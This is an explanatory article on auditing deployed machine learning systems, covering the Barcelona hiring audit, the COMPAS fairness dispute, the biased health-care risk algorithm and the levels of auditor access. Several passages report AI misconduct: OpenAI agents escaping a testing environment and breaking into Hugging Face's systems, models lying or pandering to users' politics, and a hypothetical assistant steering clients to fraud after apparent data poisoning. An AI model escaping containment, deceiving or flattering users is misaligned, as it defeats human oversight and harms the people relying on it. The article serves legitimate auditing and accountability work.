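# Auditing Deployed Machine Learning Systems and the Limits of Compliance-Based Accountability

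## What it means to audit a system already in use

Machine learning systems are programs that find patterns in past data and apply them to new cases. Employers use them to sort job applicants, courts to estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and police forces to match faces to photographs. An audit is an independent assessment of such a system, or of the organisation that runs it, against stated expectations. Its purpose is to let others hold someone to account for the results. Regulators, consulting firms, journalists, academics and campaign groups carry out audits, and several laws now require them.

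An auditor of a system already in use has to examine the model, the data that feeds it, the surrounding software, the settings somebody chose and the people who act on the output. In a hiring service in Barcelona, a great deal depended on the parts other than the model.

### A hiring service in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the economic development agency of Barcelona's city council, puts registered job seekers forward for employers' vacancies. Its analysts find candidates through TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes an audit of the whole service by the firm Eticas. The audit used about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

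The process starts when an employer sends in a vacancy. A single analyst turns its requirements into filters and keywords, runs the search, reads the profiles that TalentClue returns, and draws up a shortlist. The employer then interviews and hires from that shortlist. Neither the agency nor the auditors could find out how the search software works. It may match exact terms, compare meanings, or do both.

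The data was incomplete. Gender was missing from 24% of the records and country of origin from 14.5%, and there was nothing on candidates' skills or qualifications. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's active labour force but did not appear in the data. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records. The platform let analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency did not record which filters or keywords they used, which candidates a search left out, or why an analyst left someone off a shortlist.

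Overall, the hiring figures looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. A gap appeared when Galdón-Clavell split the shortlisting figures by pay. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, 7.43% of women reached a shortlist, against 9.45% of men. The impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, was 0.786. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.758, while for the lowest-paid jobs there was almost no gap. With no data on qualifications, Galdón-Clavell could not tell how much of the gaps came from the candidates, the platform or the analysts.

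Thresholds can matter as much as filters. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a dispute over Amazon's face recognition software, which reports a match when its confidence passes a threshold that the user can set. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default, and so probably what police would use. Settling the dispute would require checking how police departments had configured the software, which no test of the model alone could show.

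An audit should also cover the staff who use the system. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of language models in hiring, cites experimental evidence that biased recommendations change the decisions of the people who review them. Having a person make the final decision does not by itself remove the tool's influence.

In the Barcelona arrangement, the company behind TalentClue is the provider, the party that builds or sells the system. Barcelona Activa is the deployer, the party that uses it on people. The provider knows how the matching works, and the deployer holds whatever records exist of searches, shortlists and rejections. An auditor who deals with only one of them gets only part of the evidence, and either can blame the other when something goes wrong.

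### What makes an assessment an audit

People use the word "audit" for almost any study of an algorithm. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines it more narrowly as an "independent assessment of an identified audit target", made against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its stated or implied aim.

Independence here means the auditor is operationally separate from the team that engineered the system. A distinct unit inside the same company can qualify, but a product team checking its own work does not, and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests calling that an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise instead. The target must be a specific, named system, though auditors can sometimes test a stand-in. Auditors of the exam surveillance product Proctorio, for example, tested OpenCV, the open-source software underlying it. A hypothetical model that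 researchers train for their own paper does not count.

Expectations can be as loose as a set of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule. The rule, threshold or claim that an auditor chooses is the criterion, and this choice can decide the result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positives, meaning people rated high-risk who did not reoffend, and found racial disparities that disadvantaged Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool met a different standard, calibration, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both criteria were defensible, but they led to opposite conclusions about the tool.

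*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses a stricter definition of an audit than Birhane and colleagues do. It requires formal access to the system, and it holds that an effective external audit must end in a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that others know how to act on it. The Barcelona study is an audit under Birhane and colleagues' definition but a doubtful case under this one. It had access to the agency's records, but it ends in findings and recommendations rather than a verdict, and Eticas itself calls its method an impact assessment.

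Three neighbouring activities are easy to confuse with auditing:

- **Testing** measures how a system performs. Builders do it constantly. It becomes part of an audit when someone independent uses the results to judge a named system against a criterion.
- **Monitoring** is the continuing collection of measurements while a system runs. Vadlamani and colleagues would stretch the word "auditing" to cover it, but an organisation can monitor itself for years without anyone independent judging what it finds.
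- **Certification** is a formal statement that a system or organisation meets a standard. An audit can supply the grounds for one, but auditors also examine systems that no standard covers.

Compliance means meeting the requirements of a law, rule or standard, whether or not those requirements achieve their purpose. Some audits test only for compliance. Others check a provider's claims or look for harms that no law forbids.

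### What accountability requires

Accountability, the aim in Birhane and colleagues' definition, also needs defining. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), written about the institutions of the European Union, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity, and need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. Publishing data is not enough either, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it.

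Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this account to AI and is blunter about consequences: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Kun also adds a last step, changing the system, arguing that the purpose of accountability is to improve future conduct. Since a model cannot be fined or embarrassed, a person or organisation must answer for it, usually the provider or the deployer.

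Auditors seldom impose consequences themselves. Bovens observed that public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them; parliament has to press the minister, who presses the agency. Diakopoulos makes the same point about AI audits, which produce information that forums then have to understand and use. An audit's influence depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods, because an organisation under criticism will attack the weak points in the evidence.

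The record so far supports Diakopoulos. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by law firms, journalists, consultancies and others, and concluded that only some audits lead to the intended accountability. Academic authors rarely demanded specific changes when they presented their findings. The British legal group Foxglove, which uses its evidence in campaigns and legal challenges, helped overturn an algorithm for grading school exams and halt another that sorted visa applications. Birhane and colleagues picked such groups as examples, not as a sample, so the contrast provides little evidence of how often either approach works. But it fits the idea that evidence needs a forum with some power. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell recommends that organisations document search terms and demand evaluation results from vendors, but the agency, or someone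 with authority over it, has to make that happen.

### Who carries out audits

An internal auditor works for the organisation under audit. A commissioned auditor is a firm the organisation hires. An outside auditor has no contract with it, and may be a regulator, a newspaper, a university group or a charity.

The literature has no settled names for these roles, which causes confusion about firms that companies hire to audit them. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call such a firm an "external" auditor. Birhane and colleagues call it "internal" because a contract ties it to its target. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls it a "second-party" auditor. So when a company is said to have had an "external audit", readers can't tell from the term who paid for it.

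Internal audit teams can often see a system's model, data and code, whereas outsiders usually see only its outputs. But according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), the public finds internal audits less credible, partly because organisations rarely publish the results. Weak audits can also make a poor system seem trustworthy, which critics call audit washing. Outside auditors are freer to choose their targets and methods, but they are more exposed to retaliation from companies that dislike the findings.

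Audits do not always fit one category. The Barcelona study was part of an EU-funded research project whose terms limited it to bias and fairness, and the agency cooperated throughout. Eticas also sells audits commercially, and Birhane and colleagues list the city of Barcelona among its clients.

### Where algorithm auditing came from

The practice of auditing deployed systems grew out of research on discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues recount that in the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document the state of race relations. They had no civil rights statutes to invoke, so they relied on evidence and persuasion. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which testers looked for housing to measure how much race affected their treatment. Researchers later turned to correspondence studies, sending employers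 invented résumés that varied a signal such as the applicant's name. In a well-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each. Such studies are good at isolating the effect of race or sex, but usually at a single point in the process. A later analysis covered more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, and only 13 of them followed applicants as far as a job offer.

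Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed using this method on internet platforms. Their first example was SABRE, American Airlines' flight booking system, used by travel agents across the country. Agents and rival airlines noticed that it often listed American's flights first even when they were longer and more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that the company had built SABRE for this purpose, and in 1984 regulators gave anyone who asked the right to see the ranking criteria. Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to investigate such systems: reading the code, asking users what they see, querying a platform automatically, running fake accounts, and recruiting people as testers. They thought recruited testers the most promising, and doubted that code alone would reveal much, since harm may arise only when the code runs on particular data.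 They also expected companies to resist, because an algorithm audit singles out one company, whereas the housing studies had estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords. The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa points out in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) that financial auditors have an easier time because the firms they examine must hand over their data.

### The compliance model

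The SABRE affair ended with a rule. Much of today's law on algorithms begins with one, and then relies on a chain of four links:

1. A rule states what an organisation must do.
2. Someone assesses whether the organisation has done it.
3. The assessment leaves a record, such as a report or a public summary.
4. An authority enforces the rule, drawing on the record and imposing penalties where necessary.

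The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, one of seven laws and proposals that Cen and Alur compare, has all four. Organisations must assess the risks before high-risk processing of personal data. They typically do this themselves, and the assessment must describe the processing, its purposes, the risks to people and the measures against those risks. National data protection authorities enforce the requirement with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because organisations may assess themselves, the assessment need not be an audit in Birhane and colleagues' sense. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, as New York City's law does for automated hiring tools.

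There is a good case for working this way because organisations know in advance what the law expects of them and assessors have something definite to check. Cen and Alur argue that without systematic testing for compliance, nobody could enforce AI regulation. Bovens adds that actors who expect a bad judgement often change their conduct beforehand, so a working chain can prevent harm as well as punish it.

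Each step depends on the ones before it. A rule that measured only overall hiring rates would have missed the gap in Barcelona's mid-paid jobs, and even with a better rule, an assessor could not review keywords that nobody wrote down. The record then has to reach an authority that knows which organisations the law covers and is willing to act against them.

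## How an audit of a deployed system is carried out

An audit of a deployed system has seven stages. The auditor sets the scope, chooses a criterion, obtains records, runs tests, judges the results, reports them, and finally checks whether the organisation has corrected the problems. The stages overlap in practice, since auditors often have to go back and narrow the scope when records are missing.

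| Stage | What the auditor starts with | What the stage produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Earlier audits, complaints, a description of the system | A plan naming the system, the period and the risks to examine |
| Criterion | Laws, standards, the provider's claims, known harms | A measure and a threshold |
| Records | The plan, and whatever access the auditor has | Data linking inputs, outputs, decisions and outcomes |
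| Testing | The data and the criterion | Measurements, with their margins of error |
| Judgement | The measurements and the threshold | Findings |
| Report | The findings and the evidence for them | Recommendations, and a date or event that triggers the next audit |
| Correction and re-test | The recommendations, and new records | A changed system, and evidence of whether the change worked |

Much of what follows about failures comes from two studies. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, adapted a procedure for auditing information systems, with phases for planning, fieldwork and reporting, and tried it on two systems. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 auditing tools, from checklists to software, and interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build the tools.

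### Fixing the scope

This stage is harder for outsiders because they may not know which organisations use which systems. Ojewale and colleagues found 43 tools for discovering harms and choosing targets, including databases of reported incidents. These databases mostly record harms after they happen and often rely on second-hand reports.

Benbouzid and colleagues propose a procedure for auditors who work with the organisation. The auditor first maps the system onto a lifecycle that runs from defining the problem, through managing data and building the model, to deployment. For each step in scope, the auditor then picks the relevant questions from a European Commission checklist on trustworthy AI, such as whether users have received suitable training.

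Neither of the two pilots by Benbouzid and colleagues covered the whole lifecycle. One examined an industrial supplier's tool, which recommends settings for a safety component to the engineers who calibrate it. The tool was close to market, but some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible. The other examined the vision module of GARMI, a robot that assists elderly people. The module analyses the patient's face during rehabilitation exercises, and the robot stops if the expression indicates pain. This project was too new to have produced enough documentation to audit. Since neither system was in full operation, the pilots provide little evidence of how often deployed systems lack the records an audit needs. But the first pilot shows that evidence can become inaccessible before a product is launched. Benbouzid and colleagues recommend checking that a system is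 auditable before planning anything else.

After launch, the auditor also has to decide which uses the audit should cover. People use systems in ways the provider never intended, and Vadlamani and colleagues point out that an audit limited to reasonable use must define "reasonable". The dispute over Amazon's face recognition threshold was partly about this.

### Choosing the criterion

A usable criterion consists of something to measure and a threshold to compare it with. Auditors have many documents to draw on, but few are that specific. Ojewale and colleagues found 184 tools concerned with standards, far more than for any other stage of an audit, and 75 of these were statements of principle or similar documents. Some interviewees found such material too vague, while others found the checklists too narrowly concerned with fairness. One auditor asked, "What are we auditing for?" because they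 were worried by how readily lawmakers were writing audits into policy.

Benbouzid and colleagues count more than 20 ways of measuring the quality of a machine learning system, many of which contradict each other. An auditor who takes the easy option of adopting the developer's measure will miss the problems it doesn't capture.

The 2016 dispute over the COMPAS risk scores turned on this choice. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the investigation. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters treated 1 to 4 as low risk and anything above as higher risk, which gave these results:

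| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR): of those who did not reoffend, the share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR): of those who did reoffend, the share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): of those rated higher risk, the share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rows. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) distinguishes two versions of the calibration defence. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, relied on predictive parity, which requires the PPV to be equal across groups at a given cut-off. Flores and colleagues, who criticised ProPublica separately, tested for calibration proper, which requires reoffending rates to be equal across groups at every score. COMPAS roughly satisfied both criteria.

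Chouldechova then showed that the two sides' criteria could not both be met. In any group, the four quantities are tied together by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the proportion of the group that reoffends, and the other terms are as in the table.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group half the people reoffend, so p is 0.5. The tool flags 70% of the 500 reoffenders, which is 350 people. Since those 350 make up 60% of everyone flagged, the tool also flags about 233 people who do not reoffend, or 47% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the second group p is 0.3. The tool flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 140 of the 700 non-reoffenders, or 20%. The tool is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's standard, but a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely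 to be flagged in the first group.

In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With base rates that far apart, any tool with equal PPVs must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both, unless its predictions are perfect. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low and suggested 7, but Chouldechova still found a large gap at that cut-off.

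*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in applying the two-year cut-off had left too many reoffenders in the dataset, raising the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorted the PPVs, which depend on how common reoffending is. ProPublica's main finding still held, because the error barely affected the false positive rate, which is calculated only among non-reoffenders, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only among reoffenders.

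Statistics alone can't settle which criterion to use, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept. An auditor can sensibly start with what happens to people with high scores. In Broward County the scores informed decisions about whether to hold defendants in jail before trial, so a false positive could keep someone in jail. Where a high score leads to extra support, a false positive may benefit the person, and false negatives deserve more attention. The auditor should also check what the outcome data record. ProPublica counted new arrests, not new crimes. If police arrest members of one group more readily, that distorts the base rates and therefore every measure in the table.

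### Obtaining records and running tests

An auditor can get evidence from documents the organisation discloses, such as a description of the training data, or, if the organisation allows it, by querying the model or the database directly. Benbouzid and colleagues note that disclosed material is only as good as the organisation's record-keeping, and that direct access lets the auditor check that material.

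Outside auditors often lack access to an organisation's models and data, so they collect their own data. Ojewale and colleagues found 42 tools for this, such as programs that copy data from websites and schemes through which users donate their own. They found only 12 tools for controlled access to an organisation's models or data, and companies had built three-quarters of those. Collecting data independently gives auditors more freedom, but it is laborious. A journalist told the researchers that nearly every investigation needed a custom data-collection program and that these programs "break all the time".

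Auditors then have to clean the data. One government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what tables and columns meant, whether it made sense to join them, and what to measure with them. None of the 390 tools was designed for managing or processing audit data. In ProPublica's investigation, for example, reporters received scores for 18,610 people through a public records request and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They then matched these people by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records. Misspelt names and wrong dates produced some false matches, so ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and published the error rate, 3.75%, which let readers judge whether bad matches could explain the result.

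Once the data is ready, the auditor can run two kinds of test. Compliance tests compare the system with its own specification or with a rule. Custom tests look for problems the developers did not think of, though Benbouzid and colleagues warn that they make audits harder to compare. The calibration tool needed a custom test. It gave engineers a list of settings ranked by performance, and they were supposed to use their own judgement in choosing one. Nobody had logged their choices, so the auditors could not tell whether the engineers simply took the top setting. The auditors recommended logging the choices and running trials with the list shuffled, to see whether engineers would still pick the first item when a better one was lower down.

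Auditors have plenty of software for the standard measurements. Ojewale and colleagues found 116 tools for analysing performance, 63 of them for accuracy, but only two for qualitative analysis. Interviewees doubted whether some methods were valid. One objected that tests which artificially vary a system's inputs can produce combinations of features that no real user has. Operating records avoid this problem, but they cover only people who reached the system. In Barcelona, the data included no job seekers aged 55 and over.

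### Judging and reporting

A measured gap between two groups might be due to chance, so the auditor needs a rule for deciding when it is large enough to count. Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that the system complies, and rejects it only if the evidence against it passes a threshold. The choice of presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. The threshold affects how often the auditor will fail a compliant system or pass a noncompliant one. Repeating the test as new data arrive requires further safeguards.

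If the auditor fixes the threshold only after seeing the results, both sides can claim the numbers support them. When there is no accepted threshold, Benbouzid and colleagues suggest asking the developers for a structured argument that their system is good enough to use. The auditor can then challenge its assumptions and evidence one by one.

The report presents the findings and recommends corrections. It should also specify what will trigger the next audit, such as a date, a move into a new setting or a build-up of complaints. Ojewale and colleagues found the least support for this stage of an audit. Only two tools helped auditors communicate results, both by visualising data, and only 13 helped people press for change. They also found no public registry of audit reports. There may be few tools because these tasks need little software, but the interviewees worried about following through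 on their evaluations. In an earlier survey of practitioners, more than 65% said that audits lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. Ojewale and colleagues advise auditors to publish specific demands, such as a recall or a product update, because previous research found that such demands strongly affect how organisations respond.

### A worked audit: the health-care risk algorithm

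*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Places are limited because these programmes provide dedicated nurses and additional appointments, which are expensive. The researchers had unusually complete records, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores, what it was built to predict and what later happened to the patients.

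The audit compared only Black and white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Each year the algorithm gave every patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. Those above the 55th were referred to their doctor, who was asked to consider enrolling them.

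Obermeyer and colleagues accepted that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness, so they based their criterion on the programme's purpose, which was to find patients with complex health needs. If the scores served that purpose equally well for everyone, Black and white patients with the same score should be equally ill on average. They therefore compared how ill the two groups were at each score.

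At any given score, Black patients were in worse health than white patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, but measurements such as blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also showed that Black patients were sicker.

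The researchers then compared costs instead of health, and the gap nearly disappeared. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. Together, the two comparisons showed that the bias came from the developers' decision to train the algorithm to predict spending as a stand-in for need. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients, and cost $1,801 a year less on average with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted cost accurately underestimated how ill they were.

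COMPAS passed on predictive value but failed on error rates. In this case both tests measured calibration, and the result depended on which outcome the auditor chose. An auditor who had accepted cost as the target would have passed the system.

To estimate how the bias affected patients, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This rise came from the swapping procedure, although Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute it to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing the measure had a smaller effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in a model that predicted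 cost and 26.7% in one that predicted chronic conditions.

Doctors' review of the scores made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from among those with similar scores, at the same rates of enrolment, and 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health at each score had been picked.

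Findings from one hospital might not hold elsewhere, but Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then built a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. NIHCM's *Research Insights* explains that they measured the improvement by counting how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. Chicago Booth reports that this number fell by 86%. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* gives 84%, consistent with the fall it reports from nearly 50,000 conditions to fewer than 8,000. Both figures come from testing an experimental version on stored data. Patients would benefit only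 once hospitals adopted a corrected version and changed whom they enrolled.

### Correcting a live system

A live system goes on making or shaping decisions while people work out how to fix it, so an organisation may need a stopgap. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that corrections therefore have to be made quickly, under constraints that rule out retraining the whole model. This is too strong as a general rule, since the health-care algorithm could not have been fixed without training a new model.

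Changing a threshold is the quickest remedy, and the deployer can often do it alone. A hospital could lower its threshold from the 97th percentile to the 95th so that more Black patients would qualify, but it would need more places, and the ranking would be just as biased. In COMPAS, moving the threshold changed the number of errors of each kind without removing the imbalance between the groups.

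Retraining means fitting the model again on newer or better data, and it helps when the old data no longer resemble the people the system now handles. It would not have helped the hospital, because a model retrained on new claims to predict cost would have learned the same relationship between race, spending and illness.

Replacing the target variable addresses that fault directly, but it usually requires the provider's cooperation and some agreement on what the system is for. Detecting a bad target may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, which tested a detection method on the same health-care problem, compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets using a sample of 1,024 patients. Auditors can also check the choice of risk factors. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns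 to the case to study how that choice affects which patients a model identifies.

Suspending the system stops it from doing further harm, and a regulator may demand this. On 25 October 2019, the day after the study came out, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the algorithm, which they identified as Impact Pro. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes the letter, in which the departments called on the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that they described the discriminatory results as "unlawful in New York". The hospital still has to choose patients while the system is suspended, and if it goes back to an older procedure that no one has audited, that procedure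 may be no fairer.

These remedies affect only future decisions. To help people the system has already passed over, the organisation has to review past cases. The hospital could do this from its records by rescoring earlier patients with the new model and contacting those who should have qualified. Barcelona Activa could not do the same for rejected job seekers because it had not recorded which candidates its searches left out. A hospital can offer a place late, but some decisions can't be undone, such as those that kept a defendant in jail.

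The auditor then repeats the original test on records from the corrected system. The auditor also rechecks measures that looked satisfactory before, since a correction can make them worse. In the hospital experiments, the highest-risk patients accounted for 16.5% of all costs when the model predicted cost, and 12.1% when it predicted chronic conditions. A hospital that cares mainly about health needs may accept this drop, but an insurer hoping to save money may not. Benbouzid and colleagues suggest building some tests into the running system, for example by calculating a fairness measure after every batch of decisions and recording each failure, so that the next auditor can start from those results.

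## What different levels of access let an auditor establish

What an auditor can prove depends on how much of the system they can see. There are three broad levels of access. The last column of the table mostly follows Vadlamani and colleagues.

| Access level | What the auditor sees | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Outside researchers, civil society groups, users |
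| Grey-box | Some internal material, such as logs, settings or the probabilities behind an output | Deployers, commissioned auditors, regulators |
| White-box | The model, its data and its code | The provider's own teams, sometimes regulators |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show how investigators with different levels of access can support different conclusions about the same incident. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's language model, and over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. A regulator sees only the harmful advice. The firm can check its logs, its instructions to the assistant and the documents the assistant retrieved, but it can't inspect the model's internals. The model's provider can test whether corrupted training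 data caused the behaviour.

### Black-box access

A black-box auditor can show that a system fails. The ACLU did not need to see the code of Amazon's software to show that it wrongly matched members of Congress to mugshots. With enough queries, the auditor can also measure how often the system fails and whether the failures affect one group more than others. An auditor who can choose the inputs can test situations that have not yet come up in practice. ProPublica could not do this with COMPAS because it had only the scores that the county had already recorded.

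Another advantage of black-box evidence is that it comes from the actual system. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data, training procedure or model design can produce many different models, so an auditor cannot determine how the finished model behaves by inspecting these alone.

A black-box auditor cannot show that a failure never happens, because there are too many possible inputs to test. Causes are also hard to establish. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, and the auditor cannot tell which from outside. Outputs do not reveal what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully, which matters because much of US law considers intent when deciding who is to blame.

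### Grey-box access

A language model generates each word from a set of probabilities. Some grey-box auditors get a partial view of the model by reading these probabilities directly, while a black-box auditor has to estimate them by asking the same question many times. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), reading the probabilities directly allows more accurate estimates of what a model can do and tends to do.

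Other auditors get records of how the system runs, such as logs, settings and system prompts, which are standing instructions to a language model. These records are evidence of what happened to particular people and under which configuration. In the hospital audit, the researchers used such records, and their knowledge of what the model was trained to predict, to trace the bias to its source.

Deployers typically have this kind of access, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider it the most common position for an investigator. The value of this access depends on what the organisation has kept, as the missing search terms in Barcelona showed. An auditor can also learn little from a deployer's records about faults in the provider's training data.

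### White-box access

A white-box auditor can look for causes and search for failures more efficiently. The auditor can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, or train a copy of the model further to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of checking whether a language model panders to users' political views. An auditor who queries the model may find examples of pandering, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model doesn't pander. Showing that the model's internal state contains no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence. The methods for doing this are imperfect, and analysing a large model thoroughly remains an unsolved problem.

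An auditor with access to code and development records can also spot a bad decision before anyone has measured its effects. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who saw the weighting early could have asked the company to justify it.

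Even full access to the model does not show an auditor how people use it. Examining its weights, the numbers it learned in training, would not have revealed how doctors acted on the hospital's risk scores.

Outsiders rarely get this much access to the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that their access depends on the developer's discretion and often stops at black-box queries. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

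### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they choose. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is still biased. White-box methods find failures that ordinary queries miss. A weak audit can also lead to audit washing, where the audit makes a system seem more trustworthy than it is. They therefore want auditors to state what access they had, and to get more access when the stakes call for closer scrutiny. They do not claim that deeper access guarantees a good audit.

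Cen and Alur reply that auditors should have at least black-box access, and more when the question requires it. They think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors cannot design a new procedure for every system. Black-box tests work on systems with different internal designs, and auditors can reuse them when a provider changes the design.

Outside testing is also practical, because anyone who can use a product can usually test it without asking the company. The ACLU exposed errors in face recognition this way, and ProPublica found the disparities in COMPAS using public records. They might never have started if they had waited for the companies to open up their models. Their findings are consistent with Casper and colleagues' argument, because showing that a system has faults takes far less access than showing that it is safe.

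Goyal and colleagues tested how much access matters for three auditing tasks. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see.

- **Measuring a fairness gap.** The auditors estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For all but the smallest auditors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the outputs.
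- **Checking that reported answers were genuine.** On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors who saw only the final prediction scored about 0.5 however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score and internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.7.
- **Detecting lies by language models.** With one internal layer visible, auditors scored 0.92 after training on 100 conversations. Without it they scored 0.90 after 3,000. But when auditors with full access met kinds of lie they had not been trained on, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

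The first two tasks used small models trained on artificial data, so the figures would not carry over to a real hiring tool. Still, the results suggest that a law requiring audits should base an auditor's access on the claim being checked. An auditor measuring selection rates may need more data, while one checking whether a company's answers are genuine needs access to the model's internals.

Documents alone may not be enough either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

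### Checking that the audited version is the one in use

An audit describes the version that the auditor examined, so its findings may no longer apply if the provider later updates the model or the deployer changes a threshold or system prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that providers sometimes update models without telling anyone, which can prevent an outside investigator from reproducing an incident. A provider may also quietly substitute a cheaper model to save money.

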